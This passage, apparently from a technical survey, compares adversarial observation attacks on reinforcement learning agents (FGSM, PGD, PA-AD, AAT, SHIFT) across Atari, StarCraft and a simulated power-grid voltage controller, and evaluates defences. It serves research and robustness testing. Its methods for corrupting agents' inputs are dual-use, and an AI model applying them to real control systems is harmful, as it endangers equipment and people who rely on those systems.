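2. Give the true state to a second network, the adversary, which outputs a perturbation within the budget.
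3. Let the agent act on the perturbed observation, and reward the adversary with the negative of the agent's reward.
4. Update the adversary with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeat over many episodes.

The adversary needs no gradient from the agent, and it can learn to cause a small loss now in order to cause a larger one later. Sun, Zheng and colleagues report that it did significantly more damage to simulated robots than earlier attacks did. Images are much harder for it, because against an Atari agent with 28,224 inputs it would have to learn to output that many numbers at every step, which they found computationally intractable.

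The same 2021 paper also uses the adversary to train the agent. Its method, ATLA, alternates between training the adversary and training the agent, keeping the other fixed each time.

### PA-AD: learning only a direction

An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, so changing the image it sees can change at most 18 action probabilities. PA-AD, an attack by Sun, Zheng and colleagues, has a "director" that learns which change in those probabilities to aim for. Its second part, the "actor" (unrelated to the actor in an actor-critic agent), does no learning and uses gradients to compute the corresponding change to the pixels.

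1. The director receives the state and outputs a direction d, with one number per action, in which to push the agent's action probabilities.
2. The actor searches the norm ball for the observation that moves the probabilities as far as possible in that direction.
3. The agent acts on this observation, and the director receives the negative of the agent's reward.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the director.

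If the actor takes a single sign step, the perturbed observation is

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ Σ_a d_a π(a | x)).

This is FGSM with a loss that the director chooses in each state. Setting d to −1 for the favourite action and 0 for the others gives the same step as the favourite-action loss. Setting it to +1 for the worst action gives the worst-action step. Those two attacks fix the direction in advance, but the director can learn that the ledge is the better choice at the start.

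Sun, Zheng and colleagues prove that some optimal attack always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in its chosen direction. Intuitively, if moving probability from one action to another in some state lowers the return, moving more of it lowers the return further. The director therefore only has to learn the direction. The guarantee assumes that the director finds the best directions and that the actor pushes the policy as far as the budget allows, but in practice both do so only approximately.

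PA-AD needs the agent's weights, which SA-RL doesn't.

### FGSM beside learned attacks on Atari

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, compare FGSM and PA-AD with a new attack, AAT. AAT is a transformer that outputs each perturbation in one forward pass, based on recent states, actions and perturbations. Its attention covers windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps. To train it, the team first recorded 40,000 episodes of other attacks and estimated how much more damage each perturbation did than is usual in its situation. This is the advantage A. They rescaled it to

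A / (1 + λ|A|),

which can't exceed 1/λ in size, so that a few overestimates don't dominate. During an attack, the transformer receives the highest advantage that another network predicts for the current state, and generates a perturbation to match.

The table shows the average scores of two of the four agents they attacked. In the black-box rows, the attackers worked with substitute agents.

| Game and agent | Access | No attack | FGSM | PA-AD | AAT |
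|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, DQN | White-box | 355.8 | 34.3 | 46.4 | 6.6 |
| Breakout, PPO | White-box | 426.6 | 40.6 | 65.7 | 6.9 |
| Breakout, DQN | Black-box | 355.8 | 118.3 | 98.5 | 28.3 |
| Breakout, PPO | Black-box | 426.6 | 130.3 | 99.9 | 20.2 |
| Pong, DQN | White-box | 19.8 | −20.3 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Pong, PPO | White-box | 21.0 | −19.6 | −10.1 | −19.9 |
| Pong, DQN | Black-box | 19.8 | 18.4 | −10.3 | −18.3 |
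| Pong, PPO | Black-box | 21.0 | 20.3 | −15.7 | −19.0 |

When the attacker has the weights, FGSM removes about 90% of the Breakout score and makes the Pong agents lose nearly every point, where −21 is the lowest possible score. Planning can add little in this setting. The learned attacks do more damage than FGSM when the attacker lacks the weights. FGSM barely affects the Pong agents in that case, although Huang and colleagues had found significant transfer between agents in most games. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the substitutes had a different network architecture from the targets, which may explain part of the difference.

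AAT and FGSM don't appear to have the same perturbation budget. AAT has an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, or about 0.009 per pixel if the attack spreads the change evenly over 28,224 inputs. The result tables give no budget or loss for FGSM. He and colleagues remark that FGSM left visible noise while AAT's changes were minimal, so AAT's better results probably didn't come from larger perturbations. They also describe their FGSM as taking several gradient steps, which makes it closer to I-FGSM than to the one-step attack.

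PA-AD did less damage than FGSM to all four white-box agents in Breakout, and also in Chopper Command, where the DQN agent scored 789 under PA-AD and 401 under FGSM. Sun, Zheng and colleagues had, however, reported that PA-AD beat earlier attacks in every environment they tried. He and colleagues attribute PA-AD's weaker results here to its lack of memory. But a memoryless attacker that sees the full state can be optimal against a memoryless agent, and an optimal attack can't do less damage than FGSM with the same perturbation budget. So either PA-AD's training stopped well short of the optimum, or FGSM had a larger budget.

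AAT's strength also depends partly on the attacks it learns from. A fifth of its white-box training episodes come from FGSM, and most of the rest come from other hand-designed attacks. In Seaquest, AAT lowered a DQN agent's score from its normal 2,385 to 360 after training on episodes in which FGSM removed more than 80% of the reward, but only to 2,326 after training on episodes with random perturbations.

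Some of the paper's other numbers look unreliable. In Qbert, every white-box average equals the corresponding black-box average, as do most of those in Seaquest and Space Invaders, which suggests a copying error.

In a football simulator, He and colleagues also saw the attacks cause different mistakes. Under FGSM and similar attacks, the player with the ball often lost control of it. Under AAT, the player tended to pass to an opponent, which gave the other team a chance to score. This is roughly the difference between the detour and the ledge, but the evidence comes from watching matches, not from a controlled test.

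### Voltage control, with matched loss and budget

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (March 2026) compares the one-step attack with PGD, a multi-step attack, using the same loss and ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. A double DQN agent sets inverters, capacitors, transformers and batteries once an hour to keep the voltages in a simulated 123-bus power network within 5% of nominal. The attacker changes the voltage readings. PGD starts at a random point and takes 20 steps of 0.0125, which together are long enough to cross the whole ℓ∞ ball.

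| Measure over 50 simulated days | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per day | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Average reduction in Q-value | – | 0.93 | 1.88 |
| Voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Readings changed by the full budget | – | 92.1% | 43.9% |

FGSM lowers the reward more than PGD, as in some Atari games, and here it does so even with matched settings. However, PGD lowers the Q-values twice as much as FGSM and causes nearly twice as many violations. These measures can disagree because the reward also includes power losses and the cost of switching equipment, and the violation count ignores how large each violation is.

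The choice of measure matters to an operator because the violations could damage equipment. FGSM seems the more dangerous attack only when judged by the reward alone.

### Agents trained against FGSM

The same paper trained one agent on FGSM examples and another on PGD examples. The attacks began after 1,000 of the 9,000 training episodes, so that each agent could first learn the task.

| Training | Attack in the test | Reward | Voltage violations |
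|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | −9.43 | 0 |
| FGSM | PGD | −10.35 | 257 |
| PGD | FGSM | −9.16 | 0 |
| PGD | PGD | −8.49 | 0 |

Neither trained agent had any violations under FGSM, so an FGSM test alone would not have distinguished them. They differed under PGD, but the FGSM-trained agent was still well protected. It had 257 violations, 95% fewer than the undefended agent under PGD and fewer than the undefended agent had without any attack. The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, had zero accuracy under PGD. Both trained agents also earned slightly more than the undefended one on clean readings.

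Earlier attempts on images went less well. Behzadan and Munir trained DQN agents on attacked frames. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, this raised the score under attack in Pong only from −21 to −5. Zhang's group also found that simply adding attacked observations to the training data often made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of agents for battles in the video game StarCraft II. One of their baselines trains against FGSM with ε = 0.1. At each step, this attack picks one agent at random and changes its observation to lower the Q-value of the action the agent has chosen. This loss is weak because the same change may lower the Q-values of the other actions just as much, leaving the agent's choice unchanged.

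The table shows how often each team won a battle of three marines against three. EGA is a learned attack that replaces agents' actions with bad ones. Lee and colleagues' interaction-breaking attack hides the parts of an agent's observation that reveal the most about its teammates, and replaces some actions with those least connected to what the teammates do.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | EGA | Interaction-breaking |
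|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.0% | 76.3% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | 94.7% | 96.3% | 45.8% | 1.0% |
| ATLA (learned attacker) | 97.2% | 86.3% | 45.8% | 0.0% |
| Interaction-breaking | 98.6% | 87.1% | 89.0% | 78.3% |

FGSM training makes the teams almost immune to FGSM but does not protect them against the other two attacks. Across all six battle maps, FGSM-trained teams won 95.7% to 98.8% of battles under FGSM but only 1.0% to 24.0% under the interaction-breaking attack.

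This is not a fair test of one step against many, because EGA changes actions and the interaction-breaking attack changes actions and blanks out inputs, so neither stays within FGSM's budget. Teams trained against ATLA's learned attacker did just as badly, winning 0% to 24.0% across the six maps. The teams failed because they were trained on small observation changes and tested on other kinds of attack, and a better optimiser of small changes didn't help.

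### Robust regularisation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues defend an agent by making its policy change little within the norm ball. For this they use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. If D is the largest such distance between the clean and perturbed policies, over all states and all permitted observations, then the best attack lowers the value of any state by at most αD, where

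α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·max|R|.

The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward. Discounted returns can't differ by more than 200 times the largest reward, so the theorem adds information only if D is below about 1%. The theorem gives a reason to train with a penalty on changes in the policy, but it hardly guarantees a real agent's performance. For agents with random actions, the penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the MAD attack maximises.

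The theory also shows why defending is harder than attacking. In a three-state example, the best ordinary policy earns no reward once an attacker swaps the observations, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and still earns some. In some environments, no single policy is best in every state under its own strongest attacker.

### Five defences in Pong

He and colleagues also attacked defended Pong agents. The table shows the DQN agent's scores. The game-theoretic defence models the attacker and the agent as players who move in turn. The last two defences clean up the image before the agent receives it.

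| Defence | No attack | FGSM | PA-AD | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | −20.3 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Adversarial training | 17.9 | 16.1 | −4.7 | −10.2 |
| Robust regularisation | 18.9 | 17.4 | −1.4 | −8.2 |
| Game-theoretic training | 18.0 | 16.6 | −6.2 | −9.7 |
| Median filter | 18.2 | 17.7 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| Diffusion model | 19.5 | 18.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 |

All five defences keep the score under FGSM within two points of the clean score, so a test with FGSM alone could have made any of them look almost completely successful. Under AAT, the agent loses the game with each of the three trained defences and barely wins with either of the two image filters. The comparison has the same gaps in its budgets as before, but FGSM's perturbations were more visible than AAT's, so a smaller budget is unlikely to explain why FGSM failed to lower the score much.

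PA-AD looked no better than FGSM against the undefended Breakout agents, but it did far more damage to all five defended ones. Results on undefended agents are therefore a poor guide to choosing an attack for testing a defence. As with classifiers, an agent that withstands FGSM may still fail against other perturbations in the same norm ball.

FGSM is also easy to notice. In Pong, one detector flagged 83% of FGSM frames, 52% of PA-AD frames and 45% of AAT frames.

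### Should a norm limit attacks on images at all?

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that recent defences look strong because norm-bounded attacks can barely change what an image shows. Noise of 15/255 on a driving scene is easy to see, but it doesn't remove the pedestrians. Their attack, SHIFT, generates a new frame, which can leave the pedestrians out.

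SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image over a series of steps. The model learns from normal play to predict the next frame from recent frames and actions. During an attack, two gradients adjust the image at each step. One lowers Q(s, π(x̃)), the value in the true state s of the action the agent would take after seeing the false frame x̃. The other keeps the frame realistic, as scored by a network trained on clean frames. SHIFT-O generates frames that continue the true history, while SHIFT-I continues the false history the agent has already seen, so the agent can observe a whole episode that never happened.

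They tested these attacks in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, against an agent that uses a diffusion model to clean its observations. Without an attack, an undefended agent scores 34.1 in the game. MinBest lowers the score the agent gives its top-rated action, much like the attack of Huang and colleagues. The comparison doesn't include FGSM itself.

| Attack | Return | Steps with a changed action | Similarity to the true frame (SSIM) |
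|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 0.997 |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.746 |
| MinBest, 15/255 | 29.4 | 7.3% | 0.656 |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | 0.589 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 0.824 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.999 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.990 |

Raising PGD's budget fifteenfold lowers the return by only one point, and PA-AD, which plans its attack, does no better than PGD. Rotating the image by one degree does more damage than any of the norm-bounded attacks. SHIFT-O's frames are even closer to the true ones than PGD's at 1/255 when measured by structural similarity, presumably because moving or removing one small object leaves the rest of the frame unchanged. The same edit would be very large under the ℓ∞ norm.

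The results make a strong case against relying on small ℓ∞ perturbations to test such a defence, but they are weaker evidence against using norm bounds in general. The norm-bounded attacks in the table all use ℓ∞, and the ℓ1 attack of Huang and colleagues had already drawn a fake ball in Pong, changing the meaning of the picture within a norm budget. An ℓ∞ attack designed to get through the cleaning step might also do better than these standard ones.

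Ignoring small pixel changes does not protect a policy from SHIFT if the false frame shows a plausible scene. When the frame shows an empty crossing, for example, a good driver should drive on. In Pong, agents with robust regularisation lost every point to SHIFT-O. A defence would need other evidence about the true state, such as a second sensor. Sun, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SHIFT-O's edits can clash with earlier frames, and that one look at the true state is enough to expose SHIFT-I.

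### Reasons to keep FGSM

FGSM still gives cheap proof of weakness, since nobody has to train an attacker first. The undefended Atari agents all fail this test.

The one-step attack saves time mainly in preparation rather than at each decision. SA-RL and PA-AD must train an attacker for each agent, AAT needs tens of thousands of recorded episodes, and SHIFT needs a new diffusion model for each environment. Once trained, AAT took only 1.5 to 2.6 milliseconds per perturbation, compared with 4.3 to 9.6 for the multi-step "FGSM" of He and colleagues. A true one-step version would need only one gradient per perturbation.

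FGSM is also easy to reproduce. If a paper states the loss, norm, budget and input scale, two teams with the same agent and observation get the same perturbation. A learned attacker also depends on random seeds, training time and many settings, so a weak result may mean that the agent is robust or that the attacker learned badly. Running FGSM with the same budget can reveal a badly trained attacker. If the agent scores clearly lower under FGSM than under the learned attack, as the Breakout agents did under PA-AD, the learned attack is not close to the worst case.
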